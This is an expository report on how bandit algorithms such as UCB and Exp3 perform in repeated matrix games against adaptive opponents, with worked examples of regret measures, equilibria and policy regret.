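# Regret-minimising learners in repeated matrix games: how UCB, Exp3 and related algorithms behave against other adaptive agents

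## Repeated matrix games, bandit feedback and regret

In a repeated matrix game, the same players choose actions simultaneously in each round, and a fixed table determines the payoffs for each combination of actions. A bandit algorithm chooses among actions based on the payoffs from its earlier choices. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", because the original problem concerned a gambler facing a row of them. Slot machines do not react to the gambler, whereas this report concerns payoffs that come from a game in which the other player is also learning.

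Such situations arise in practice. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2024) studies pricing software at competing firms, where each program adjusts its price by trial and error and may have no information about its rival. *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, 2020) gives the example of network intrusion, in which neither attacker nor defender initially knows how likely each pair of moves is to end in detection. Researchers also run learning algorithms against copies of themselves to compute good strategies for large games, including poker and Stratego.

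### Matrix games, equilibrium and value

A two-player matrix game consists of a list of actions for each player and a table of payoffs. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The table gives the row player's payoff, and the column player receives the negative of that number.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
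| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A player who settles on one action uses a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities over actions, from which the player draws a new action each round. The payoff of a mixed strategy is an expected value. In an example from Nachbar's *Game Theory Basics I* (2023), the opponent plays Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Rock then earns 0 × 1/6 − 1 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/2 = 1/6 per round on average. Scissors also earns 1/6, and Paper earns −1/3. A best response is any strategy that earns the most against the opponent's strategy, so here Rock, Scissors and every mixture of the two are best responses.

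A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Rock-Paper-Scissors has exactly one, in which both players give each action probability 1/3. It has no pure-strategy equilibrium because every action loses to another.

In Rock-Paper-Scissors one player's gain is always the other's loss, which makes it a zero-sum game. Games of this class have a property that most others lack. Write u(p, q) for the row player's expected payoff when the row player uses mixed strategy p and the column player uses q. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that

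max over p of min over q of u(p, q) = min over q of max over p of u(p, q).

The left side is the most the row player can guarantee against any opponent, and the right side is the least the column player can hold the row player to. The two are equal, and this amount is the value of the game, which is the row player's expected payoff in every Nash equilibrium. Rock-Paper-Scissors has value 0, which either player can secure by randomising evenly. A player can earn more than the value against a weak opponent. O'Donoghue and colleagues consider one who plays Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Always playing Rock earns an average of 0.4 per round against this opponent, while the equilibrium strategy earns 0.

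Common-payoff games are the opposite extreme, in which all players receive the same amount and the only difficulty is coordination. *Analyzing Games* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2006) gives an example in which two players each choose Left or Right and earn 1 apiece if they match and 0 if they do not. It is an equilibrium for both to choose Left or for both to choose Right. In a third equilibrium, each player tosses a fair coin and earns an average of only 1/2. Because these equilibria pay different amounts, the game has no single value in the zero-sum sense.

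General-sum games place no restriction on how the players' payoffs relate. This report uses the prisoner's dilemma as its main example, in the form given by Douglas and colleagues, who interpret the two actions, H and L, as a high price and a low price. Each player earns β if both choose H and γ if both choose L. If one chooses L and the other chooses H, the player who chose L earns 1 and the other earns 0. The parameters satisfy 1 > β > γ > 0, and all numerical examples use β = 0.6 and γ = 0.3. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

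| | H | L |
|---|---|---|
| **H** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| **L** | 1, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

L pays more than H whatever the other player does. It pays 1 rather than 0.6 if the other chooses H, and 0.3 rather than 0 if the other chooses L. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore (L,L), although both players would do better at (H,H). With β above one half, (H,H) also pays more than taking turns exploiting each other, which averages 0.5 per player.

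### Two bandit problems, and why a learning opponent fits the first badly

In the stochastic bandit problem, each action has a fixed payoff distribution that the learner does not know. Each time the learner plays an action, it receives an independent draw from that distribution, so the action's average observed payoff approaches the distribution's mean with more plays. The learner must divide its rounds between finding out which action is best and playing the one that looks best so far.

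*The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) drops the assumption that payoffs come from probability distributions. In its adversarial bandit problem, the payoffs can be any sequence of numbers within a known range, including one designed to hurt the learner.

This difference can make a good rule useless. Suppose a learner sees the payoffs of all actions after each round and always plays the action with the highest total so far. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that this rule is optimal when payoffs are independent draws from fixed distributions, but gives a two-action sequence on which it earns almost nothing, because the payoff of 1 keeps going to the action the rule has just passed over. Playing either action throughout would have earned about half the maximum. Any deterministic rule has the same weakness,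 so a learner facing an adversary has to randomise, because an adversary who knows the rule can compute its next choice and put the payoff on another action.

Some opponents turn a matrix game into a stochastic bandit. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out the simplest case, an opponent with only one action. An opponent who always draws from the same mixed strategy has the same effect. Against the weak player, who plays Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the learner's own choices of Rock, Paper and Scissors are equivalent to three slot machines with mean payoffs of 0.4, −0.4 and 0.

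The row player's expected payoffs in each round depend on the column player's current mixed strategy. A column player that learns revises this strategy in response to the row player's past actions, so the row player's own actions affect the payoffs it will face later. Suppose Rock has won 20 times in a row because the opponent kept playing Scissors, and the opponent then switches to Paper. Rock now loses every round, but its average payoff over all uses stays above zero for another 19 losses, so a learner that relies on these averages will keep rating Rock highly. For this reason, Ito, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*, could not simply carry over their algorithm's guarantees from the stochastic problem, even with both players running that same algorithm.

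In the prisoner's dilemma, the averages can even rank the actions in the wrong order. If the opponent chooses H in half the rounds, independently of the learner, then H averages 0.3 and L averages 0.65, and the learner correctly finds L better. But if the two players, each adjusting to its own payoffs, happen to always choose the same action, then H averages 0.6 and L averages 0.3. Douglas and colleagues note that, in general, the average payoff of H is β times the share of the learner's H rounds in which the other player also chose H. That share depends on how the two players' histories line up and does not reflect a fixed distribution.

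O'Donoghue and colleagues measured how much the wrong model can hurt a learner, using random games with ten actions for the learner and five for the opponent. One learner used a version of UCB, a standard stochastic-bandit algorithm, that treated its ten actions as ten slot machines. The opponent knew the payoff table and the learner's strategy in every round, and chose its best response. The learner's payoff was negative in every round and averaged −1.71. A version of UCB that took the opponent's actions into account averaged 0.30 against the same kind of opponent, so the losses were avoidable. This opponent is a worst case, and one that must learn the payoff table and predict the learner's strategy will usually do less damage.

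From here on, an adaptive opponent is one whose choices depend on the history of play, including the learner's past actions. Examples include other bandit algorithms and players who try to exploit the learner. Auer and colleagues originally assumed that all payoffs were fixed before the first round, which excludes such opponents. To apply their results to games, they allowed an adversary who knows the learner's algorithm and the outcomes of all its earlier random draws. Even this adversary does not know the draw for the current round, because the players move at the same time, so randomising still gives the learner some protection.

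### What the learner sees after a round

Suppose the learner plays Rock and the opponent plays Paper. Under full feedback, the learner sees what each of its actions would have earned: −1 for Rock, 0 for Paper and 1 for Scissors. Much of the older theory assumes full feedback. Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the −1 it received. Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, compare bandit feedback to driving to work, where a driver learns how long the chosen route took but not how long the others would have taken.

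Ito and colleagues call the two forms of bandit feedback uninformed and informed. An uninformed learner sees only its own payoff. It need not know the payoff table, or even that an opponent exists. An informed learner also sees the opponent's action, so it knows that a payoff of −1 belongs to the cell where Rock meets Paper.

If the informed learner already knows the whole table, it can use the opponent's action to work out what each of its own actions would have earned, so it has full feedback. Otherwise, it has to learn the table one entry at a time, and it controls only the row. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, if the opponent never plays Scissors, the learner never observes a third of the table. Most models also add random noise to the payoffs, so one observation gives only an estimate of an entry.

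Researchers use the term "bandit feedback" inconsistently. O'Donoghue and colleagues use it for the informed case, whereas Ito and colleagues (2025) use it for the uninformed one. The distinction matters when choosing an algorithm, because one designed for uninformed feedback can run in either setting by ignoring the opponent's actions, but one that needs those actions can run only in the informed setting.

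### External regret

A learner's total payoff is hard to interpret by itself, since a poor total may reflect a strong opponent or an unfavourable game. Regret measures how much more some simple alternative would have earned. Blum and Mansour give the example of a client who buys a decision-making algorithm and later complains that a simple policy of their own would have done better.

For external regret the simple policy is to play one action throughout. Let aₜ be the learner's action in round t, bₜ the opponent's action, and u(a, b) the learner's payoff when a meets b. Over T rounds the external regret is

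R(T) = maxₐ Σₜ u(a, bₜ) − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ),

with both sums running from t = 1 to T. The first term is the total of the best single action against the actions that the opponent actually played, and the second is what the learner earned. The table works this out for five rounds of Rock-Paper-Scissors.

| Round | Opponent | Learner | Learner's payoff | Always Rock | Always Paper | Always Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
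| 1 | Paper | Rock | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Rock | Paper | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | Paper | Rock | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Scissors | Rock | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | Paper | Paper | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **0** | **−2** | **0** | **2** |

The best single action was Scissors, with a total of 2. The learner earned 0, so its external regret is 2, or 0.4 per round. It has regret even though it broke even, which is all the value of the game guarantees, because the opponent favoured Paper and the learner did not exploit this. Regret can also be negative: a learner who had won all five rounds would have earned 5 and had a regret of −3. Many theorems assume payoffs between 0 and 1. Adding 1 to every Rock-Paper-Scissors payoff and halving the result brings the payoffs into that range and also halves the regret.

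Blum and Mansour consider a stricter benchmark than the best single action, namely the best sequence of actions, which can change every round. No algorithm can guarantee losses close to this benchmark. For any algorithm with N actions, there is a sequence of losses, each 0 or 1, on which the algorithm loses at least 1 − 1/N per round on average while the best sequence of actions loses nothing. In each round, the action the algorithm is least likely to choose has a loss of 0 and all the others have a loss of 1. With three actions, the average shortfall is at least two thirds per round, however long the game lasts. Intermediate measures, such as swap regret, capture how much the learner would have gained by systematically replacing one action with another.

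The formula holds the opponent's recorded actions fixed. Scissors would have earned 2 against the five actions in the table, but if the learner had played Scissors every round, an adaptive opponent might have switched to Rock by the third. External regret is therefore exact for the recorded play, but only sometimes a good estimate of what a different policy would have earned.

A no-regret learner is one whose external regret per round goes to zero whatever the opponent does. The statistician James Hannan showed in 1957 that a player can achieve this by responding to a smoothed version of the opponent's past play. Computer scientists rediscovered his work in the 1990s, as Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010) recount in *A Conversation with James Hannan*. Auer and colleagues, who introduced the bandit algorithm Exp3, extended the result to unknown repeated games, in which a player sees only its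 own payoffs. They proved that in a zero-sum game, a player who knows only its number of actions and the range of the payoffs can secure an average payoff that approaches at least the value of the game.

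## Choosing what to measure: return, regret or distance from equilibrium

Anyone comparing two learners has to decide what counts as doing well. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, argued that results were hard to compare because researchers had different aims and often didn't state them. They identified five research agendas.

Under the computational agenda, learning is a way to calculate equilibria, and a good learner gets close to one quickly. Under the descriptive agenda, researchers model how people, animals or organisations learn, and a good model matches their behaviour. The normative agenda concerns which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other, so that neither player would gain by switching rules. The other two agendas are prescriptive and concern how agents should learn. In the cooperative version, a designer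 controls all the agents and wants a high joint payoff. In the non-cooperative version, a designer wants one agent to earn as much as possible among others that may also be learning.

Cumulative return, the sum of a learner's payoffs, directly measures success in the non-cooperative agenda. Bouzy and Métivier (2010) adopted this agenda in *Multi-agent Learning Experiments on Repeated Matrix Games* and scored their tournaments by cumulative return. The score depends on which other algorithms take part. They point out that if algorithm A does well against algorithm C and algorithm B does badly, including C favours A and leaving it out favours B. A high return is therefore evidence only about performance against opponents similar to those in the test.

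Shoham and colleagues describe a standard that also covers unfamiliar opponents. The designer names a class of target opponents, and the algorithm must earn close to the maximum possible against any of them. Against any other opponent, it must earn at least roughly what it could guarantee itself. It must also do well in self-play, where both players run the same algorithm.

### External regret against tit-for-tat

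Regret compares the return with a benchmark, and the wrong benchmark can reverse the ranking of two policies. In the prisoner's dilemma introduced earlier, each player earns 0.6 at (H,H) and 0.3 at (L,L), and L earns 1 against H. Suppose the opponent uses tit-for-tat, which plays H in the first round and then copies the learner's previous action. The table compares two simple policies against this opponent over 1,000 rounds.

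| Learner | Opponent's recorded actions | Return | Best single action against them | External regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always L | H once, then L 999 times | 1 + 999 × 0.3 = 300.7 | L, with 300.7 | 0 |
| Always H | H 1,000 times | 1,000 × 0.6 = 600 | L, with 1,000 | 400 |

The learner with no regret earned about half as much as the learner with a regret of 400. The benchmark of 1,000 is what L would have earned if tit-for-tat had kept playing H, because external regret is calculated without allowing for the opponent's reaction. Tit-for-tat would actually have switched to L in the second round, for a total of 300.7.

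Every no-regret learner has this problem in the prisoner's dilemma. The payoff from L is always at least 0.3 higher than the payoff from H, so each use of H adds at least 0.3 to external regret. A learner's regret per round can therefore approach zero only if the share of rounds in which it uses H also approaches zero, even if the opponent would have rewarded H. Shoham and colleagues objected to no-regret learning because it rules out cooperation through strategies such as tit-for-tat.

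### Nash-value regret and pure-strategy maximin regret

In a zero-sum game, the value provides a benchmark that does not depend on the opponent's play. Write v for the value. Nash-value regret, the measure that O'Donoghue and colleagues used, is

N(T) = Tv − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ).

Ito and colleagues proposed a lower benchmark in 2026, the most that a player can guarantee with a single action. Write this amount as w = maxₐ min_b u(a, b). Pure-strategy maximin regret, or PSMR, is then

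PSMR(T) = Tw − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ).

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, v is 0, and w is −1 because every action loses to another. The learner in the earlier five-round example broke even and had an external regret of 2. Its Nash-value regret was 0 and its PSMR was −5.

The same order holds in every zero-sum game: PSMR ≤ Nash-value regret ≤ external regret. The left inequality holds because a pure strategy is a special case of a mixed one, so w cannot exceed v. For the right inequality, an equilibrium strategy for the learner earns at least v on average against any action, so its expected total against the opponent's recorded actions is at least Tv. That total is a weighted average of the single actions' totals against the same record, so the best single action would have earned at least Tv, which is the benchmark in Nash-value regret.

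The order matters because learners can achieve stronger guarantees against lower benchmarks. Suppose a player earns 1 for guessing a coin toss correctly and loses 1 otherwise, and the opponent tosses a fair coin. Every learner earns 0 on average, which is the value of this game, so its expected Nash-value regret is 0. But after 10,000 tosses, one side will usually have come up more often, and always guessing that side would have earned about 80 in total, on average. External regret therefore grows in proportion to √T through luck alone. Ito and colleagues remove this effect by using a version that averages over the randomness before picking the best action. Even with this version, no bandit algorithm can in general guarantee regret below order √T.

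For a fixed game, the next table shows how the best known guarantees against an arbitrary opponent grow with the number of rounds. In a strict pure equilibrium, each player uses a single action and would get a lower payoff by switching if no one else did.

| Measure | Learner sees only its own payoff | Learner also sees the opponent's action |
|---|---|---|
| External regret | √T | √T |
| Nash-value regret | √T | (log T)² |
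| PSMR | log T with a strict pure equilibrium; bounded if no single action secures the value | log T |

*Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) proves the (log T)² guarantee for all finite zero-sum games. This was previously known under bandit feedback only for games with two actions per player. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and (log T)² is about 191. But Zhang's bound includes a constant that depends on the payoff table and can be large, so the better rate may matter only in long matches.

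Nash-value regret can grow at different rates for different algorithms, even in a two-by-two game. *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (2023) considers one with payoffs of 2/3 and 1/3 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The version of UCB designed for matrix games can incur regret of order √(T log T) in this game, while other algorithms achieve (log T)².

Nash-value regret and PSMR rank learners exactly as cumulative return does, because their benchmarks depend only on the game. They also test whether a learner earned a guaranteed amount, but they can fail to show that it could have earned much more. *Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) notes that Nash-value regret can be negative when the opponent plays badly. Against the weak Rock-Paper-Scissors player described earlier, a learner that randomises evenly has an expected Nash-value regret of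 0, although always playing Rock would have earned about 400 over 1,000 rounds.

PSMR is an even weaker test in Rock-Paper-Scissors, where a learner could lose every round and still have a PSMR of 0. In any game whose value exceeds w by Δ, PSMR equals Nash-value regret minus ΔT, so a learner with external regret of at most c√T has a PSMR of at most c√T − ΔT. This bound never exceeds c²/(4Δ) and eventually becomes negative. The PSMR entry in the table is therefore bounded because the benchmark is easy.

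### Swap regret and the duality gap

Swap regret has a higher benchmark than external regret. It allows a different substitute for each action the learner used:

S(T) = max over f of Σₜ u(f(aₜ), bₜ) − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ),

where f assigns a substitute to every action. In the five-round example, the learner played Rock against Paper, Paper and Scissors, for a total of −1. Scissors would have earned 2 in those rounds. The learner also played Paper against Rock and Paper, for a total of 1, and no substitute would have earned more. Its swap regret was therefore 3, compared with an external regret of 2. Swap regret is never the smaller of the two, because f can replace every action with the same one.

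Hartline's intuition for the stricter benchmark is that a learner that uses different actions in different rounds appears to have information that distinguishes those rounds, and low swap regret means it has made full use of that information. Low swap regret also limits how much an informed opponent can gain at the learner's expense. But swap regret still holds the opponent's recorded actions fixed, so it gives the same misleading results of 0 and 400 against tit-for-tat.

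The duality gap measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium in a zero-sum game. For mixed strategies p and q, it is

D(p, q) = maxₐ u(a, q) − min_b u(p, b).

This gap is the total that the two players could gain per round if each best responded to the other's current strategy. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. If p and q are the frequencies with which the players used their actions over a match of T rounds, the gap equals the sum of their external regrets divided by T. In the five-round example, the opponent's external regret was 3, because always playing Paper would have earned it 3 instead of 0. The two players' regrets add up to 5, and dividing by the five rounds gives a gap of 1.

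If both players' regret per round vanishes, their average strategies must approach equilibrium. *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (2026) uses this link to bound how fast they can approach it. For deterministic procedures with full feedback, the sum of the two players' regrets in the worst game eventually reaches at least the order of the logarithm of the number of actions available to the player with fewer. The gap between the average strategies and equilibrium can then shrink no faster than that logarithm divided by the number of rounds.

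A small gap for average strategies does not imply that the players' current strategies have settled. Playing an equilibrium strategy also does not win tournaments. Shoham and colleagues cite the 2005 Rock-Paper-Scissors championship in Toronto, which had 495 entrants. The winner said he tried to work out what his opponents were thinking, whereas an equilibrium player would only have broken even on average.

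### Policy regret: letting the opponent react

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, addressed the problem with external regret by changing the benchmark. Let Vₐ be the total that the learner would have earned by playing a in every round, with the opponent reacting to those actions. Policy regret is

P(T) = maxₐ Vₐ − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ).

Against tit-for-tat over 1,000 rounds, Vₐ is 600 for H and 300.7 for L. Policy regret is therefore 0 for always playing H and 299.3 for always playing L. To calculate policy regret, an evaluator has to restart the opponent and play each alternative from the first round, whereas external regret requires only the payoff table and a record of the match.

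Arora and colleagues also observe that an algorithm can lower its external regret without learning to choose good actions, by making the alternatives look bad. In the tit-for-tat example, always playing L makes H look bad because it provokes the opponent into playing L, and against those moves H would have earned only 0.6 over the whole match.

No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an adversary that sets all later losses according to the learner's first action. A similar difficulty arises in the prisoner's dilemma when an opponent plays H until the learner first plays L, and then plays L forever. Until then, this opponent looks identical to one who always plays H. Against the unconditional player, the learner must soon switch to L to earn 1 per round instead of 0.6. Against the unforgiving player, switching lowers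 the learner's payoff by at least 0.3 in every later round. The learner can tell them apart only by playing L, which triggers the unforgiving player's permanent switch to L.

Policy-regret guarantees become possible if the opponent responds only to the learner's last m actions, as tit-for-tat does with m = 1. Arora and colleagues have the learner repeat each chosen action for a block of rounds and feed the block's average payoff to an ordinary bandit algorithm. Only the first m rounds of a block reflect the learner's earlier choices. Longer blocks reduce this distortion but give the algorithm fewer decisions to learn from. With the best block length, an external-regret guarantee of order √T becomes a policy-regret guarantee of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, the external-regret bound is 1,000 and the policy-regret bound is 10,000, ignoring constants.

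Low policy regret and low external regret can also be incompatible. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) constructs an adversary whose payoffs to the learner depend on the learner's last two actions. If those were the same, the learner earns 1/2 for repeating the action and 1 for switching. If they differed, it earns 0 whatever it plays next. Playing one action forever earns 1/2 per round, the most possible in the long run, but external regret grows by 1/2 per round because switching would have earned 1 each time. Any learner with low external regret against this adversary earns almost nothing per round.

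This conflict need not arise between two learning algorithms. Arora and colleagues call an algorithm stable if changing the opponent's last m actions has only a small total effect on the algorithm's mixed strategies. They prove that when two stable no-regret learners play each other, both also have low policy regret. Exp3 is stable, but tit-for-tat is not, because its next move depends entirely on the learner's last action. Their version of policy regret replaces only the most recent m actions, where m grows more slowly than √T. Changing a longer run of actions could still increase the learner's return, as a game from Shoham and colleagues shows.

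| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down gives the row player a higher payoff than Up, whatever the column player does, so a no-regret row player ends up playing Down. A column player who is also learning responds with Left, and the row player earns 2 per round. A row player who always plays Up earns 3 per round once the column player learns to respond with Right. The row player would not discover this by switching to Up briefly, because the column player needs time to learn.

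### Repeated Policy Regret

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, extended the benchmark from single actions to whole strategies. A strategy here gives the probability of each action after every possible history, and players may change their strategies from round to round. Let U(π, ρ) be the learner's expected total payoff when it uses the sequence of strategies π and the opponent uses ρ. Let C be the set of alternatives under consideration. In terms of payoffs, Repeated Policy Regret, or RP-Regret, is

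RP(T) = max over σ in C of U(σ, ρ) − U(π, ρ).

External regret holds the opponent's actions fixed, whereas RP-Regret holds the opponent's strategies fixed and lets the opponent's actions change. If both players use tit-for-tat, they play H throughout, and each has an external regret of 400 over 1,000 rounds. The best response to tit-for-tat is to play H for 999 rounds and L in the last, which earns 600.4, compared with 600 for playing H throughout. RP-Regret is therefore at most 0.4, however long the match lasts.

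Liu and colleagues prove that RP-Regret per round cannot always go to zero without restrictions on the alternatives and the opponent. The total change in an alternative's strategy over time must grow more slowly than T. Otherwise, in a coin-guessing game, the benchmark could be a player who happens to guess every toss correctly, while the learner is right at most half the time. The alternatives must also have imperfect recall, because a strategy that can distinguish every history could count the rounds and make the same lucky guesses without changing over time.

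The opponent needs imperfect recall too, since its response to an early move could otherwise determine the rest of the match. Limiting its memory to one round is not enough, because an opponent can preserve information from the start of the match by repeating its own last action.

For this reason, the main condition requires the influence of the past to fade exponentially. If two histories agree in the last ℓ rounds, the ratio of any action's probabilities after the two histories must lie between 1 − γ^(ℓ+1) and 1/(1 − γ^(ℓ+1)), for some constant γ below 1. This excludes exact tit-for-tat, which plays H with probability 1 after some histories and 0 after others.

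RP-Regret remains hard to minimise under these conditions. The probability of a history is a product of the probabilities of the choices made in successive rounds, which makes the optimisation problem non-convex. A method that improves the strategy step by step can therefore get stuck at a poor solution. The number of histories also grows exponentially with the length of memory. Liu and colleagues offer three approaches, one of which assumes access to a solver for non-convex problems, which may require an impractical amount of computation.

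Their second algorithm minimises a simpler measure, Local RP-Regret, which adds up the gains from changing the strategy in one round at a time. Each gain is linear in the changed strategy, so the learner can use projected gradient descent. It takes a small step in the direction that improves its payoff and then moves to the nearest permitted strategy. The guarantee requires γ to be at most 1/8 in a two-player game. Under this limit, an opponent who plays H half the time after one history must play H between about 44% and 56% of the time after every other history, so the opponent can barely react to the learner.

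The third algorithm is for opponents who change their strategies slowly. It treats the last M rounds as a state and optimises the long-run frequency of each combination of state and actions, because the expected payoff is linear in these frequencies. Every player must play every action with at least a minimum probability, a condition that tit-for-tat with occasional random moves meets. RP-Regret per round falls below ε once T exceeds roughly Δ/ε⁴, where Δ is now the total change in the strategies of the opponents and the alternatives.

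Both algorithms use the opponent's strategy after each round, including its action probabilities after histories that did not occur. A bandit learner never sees this information, so for now RP-Regret is more useful for evaluating a bandit learner in simulation than for training one.

Low RP-Regret for all players also leads to equilibria of the repeated game. Liu and colleagues prove that if all players achieve it over a fixed number of rounds and then repeat the same sequence of strategies forever, the result is an approximate subgame perfect Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain much after any history from a deviation that changes slowly over time. Low Local RP-Regret against arbitrarily changing alternatives would remove the restriction to slowly changing deviations, but their gradient method does not achieve it.

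They also give a separate algorithm for computing an approximate subgame perfect coarse correlated equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the players coordinate through shared random recommendations, and none can gain by committing in advance to ignore them. The error shrinks in proportion to T^(−2/7), where T is the number of iterations, so halving it takes about 11 times as many.

Liu and colleagues tested Local RP-Regret in Stag Hunt, a game with a good and a bad equilibrium.

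| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 1, 1 | 0.1, 0.8 |
| **Hare** | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Stag is a best response only if the other player chooses it with probability at least 2/3, so players who start out uncertain may settle on Hare. Liu and colleagues had both players minimise Local RP-Regret for 100,000 iterations, with a step size of 0.01 and a memory of 1, 2 or 3 rounds. Over 10,000 runs from random starting strategies, minimising this measure led players to (Stag, Stag) more often. Both players ran the same algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show how that algorithm would perform against Exp3 or an opponent who always plays Hare.

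### Matching the measure to the purpose

| Purpose | Measure | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Find which learner earns most against chosen opponents | Cumulative return | The learner's payoffs |
| Check for a better single action when the opponent does not react | External regret | Payoff table and opponent's actions |
| Check for a better substitute for each action | Swap regret | Payoff table and both players' actions |
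| Check that a learner secures the value of a zero-sum game | Nash-value regret | Value of the game and learner's payoffs |
| Check that it secures what one action could guarantee | PSMR | Payoff table and learner's payoffs |
| Measure distance from equilibrium in a zero-sum game | Duality gap | Payoff table and both strategies |
| Check for a better single action when the opponent reacts | Policy regret | An opponent that can replay the match |
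| Check for a better strategy when the opponent reacts | RP-Regret | The opponent's full strategy |

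## Choosing a learner that sees only its own payoffs: UCB, Exp3 and Tsallis-INF

UCB, Exp3 and Tsallis-INF all work with uninformed feedback, and each needs to know only its number of actions, m, and the range of the payoffs. UCB has strong guarantees when the opponent plays a fixed mixed strategy, but none against an opponent who can predict its actions. Exp3 and Tsallis-INF randomise, and their guarantees hold against every opponent.

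### UCB

UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". The standard version, UCB1, comes from *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) and assumes payoffs between 0 and 1.

1. Play each action once.
2. Before every later round, compute an index for each action a: x̄ₐ + √(2 ln t / nₐ). Here x̄ₐ is the average payoff from a so far, nₐ is the number of times the learner has played a, and t is the number of rounds played.
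3. Play the action with the highest index, then update its average and count.

The average favours actions that have given high payoffs. The square-root term is a bonus for uncertainty. An action's bonus shrinks when the learner plays that action and grows slowly while it plays others, so UCB eventually returns to every action.

The size of the bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If an action has a fixed mean payoff, the probability that its average over n plays falls short of the mean by the full bonus is at most t⁻⁴. The best action's index is therefore almost always at least its true mean, and a worse action can have a higher index only while its own bonus is large. If action a's mean is Δₐ below the best action's, UCB1 plays it on average at most 8 ln T/Δₐ² times, plus a constant of about 4. The expected regret is therefore at most the sum of 8 ln T/Δₐ over the worse actions, plus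 a small constant.

Against the weak Rock-Paper-Scissors player who chooses Scissors 60% of the time, Rock averages 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, Scissors 0.5 and Paper 0.3. The regret bound is 555 after 10,000 rounds, or about 1,110 on the original scale from −1 to 1. After a million rounds, it is still only about 1,660 on the original scale. The proof requires each action's expected payoff to stay the same whatever has happened before, which is true of this opponent but not of one that learns.

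### Exp3

Exp3 stands for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". The original version by Auer and colleagues also assumes payoffs between 0 and 1 and has one parameter, γ, between 0 and 1.

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. In each round, set the probability of action a to pₐ = (1 − γ)wₐ/W + γ/m, where wₐ is its weight and W is the sum of all weights.
3. Draw an action from these probabilities and observe its payoff x.
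4. Divide x by the probability of the chosen action to get the estimate x̂ = x/p. Multiply that action's weight by exp(γx̂/m) and leave the other weights unchanged.

Dividing an observed payoff by the probability of playing that action is called importance weighting, and it compensates for the rounds in which the learner did not see the action's payoff. If an action would earn x and the learner plays it with probability p, the estimate is x/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, which averages to x. Exp3's running totals therefore estimate what each action would have earned over all rounds against the moves the opponent made. UCB's averages cover only the rounds in which it played the action, and these may not be typical.

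However, these estimates are noisy, because an action with probability 0.01 that earns 1 counts as having earned 100. The γ/m term in step 2 limits the noise by keeping every probability at or above γ/m. No estimate can then exceed m/γ, so a single round can multiply a weight by at most e, about 2.7. The term also keeps the learner trying actions that gave low payoffs at first but may have improved since.

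### Seven rounds of Rock-Paper-Scissors

The table shows both algorithms playing the same opponent, with a win worth 1, a tie 1/2 and a loss 0. Exp3 uses γ = 0.3, which is far too high for a long match but makes the changes visible. To keep the comparison simple, we assume that Exp3's random draws match UCB's choices in the first six rounds. The last two columns give the values for Rock, Paper and Scissors before each round.

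| Round | Opponent | Learner | Payoff | UCB indices | Exp3 probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paper | Rock | 0 | – | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 2 | Rock | Paper | 1 | – | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 3 | Paper | Scissors | 1 | – | 0.31, 0.38, 0.31 |
| 4 | Scissors | Paper | 0 | 1.48, 2.48, 2.48 | 0.29, 0.35, 0.36 |
| 5 | Paper | Scissors | 1 | 1.67, 1.68, 2.67 | 0.29, 0.35, 0.36 |
| 6 | Rock | Scissors | 0 | 1.79, 1.77, 2.27 | 0.27, 0.33, 0.41 |
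| 7 | | | | 1.89, 1.84, 1.76 | 0.27, 0.33, 0.41 |

In round 4, Paper and Scissors tie, and UCB takes the one listed first. In round 7 it will certainly play Rock, although Rock has earned nothing and Scissors has won two of its three rounds. Rock has the largest bonus because UCB has tried it only once. Exp3 picks at random and will play Rock with probability 27%.

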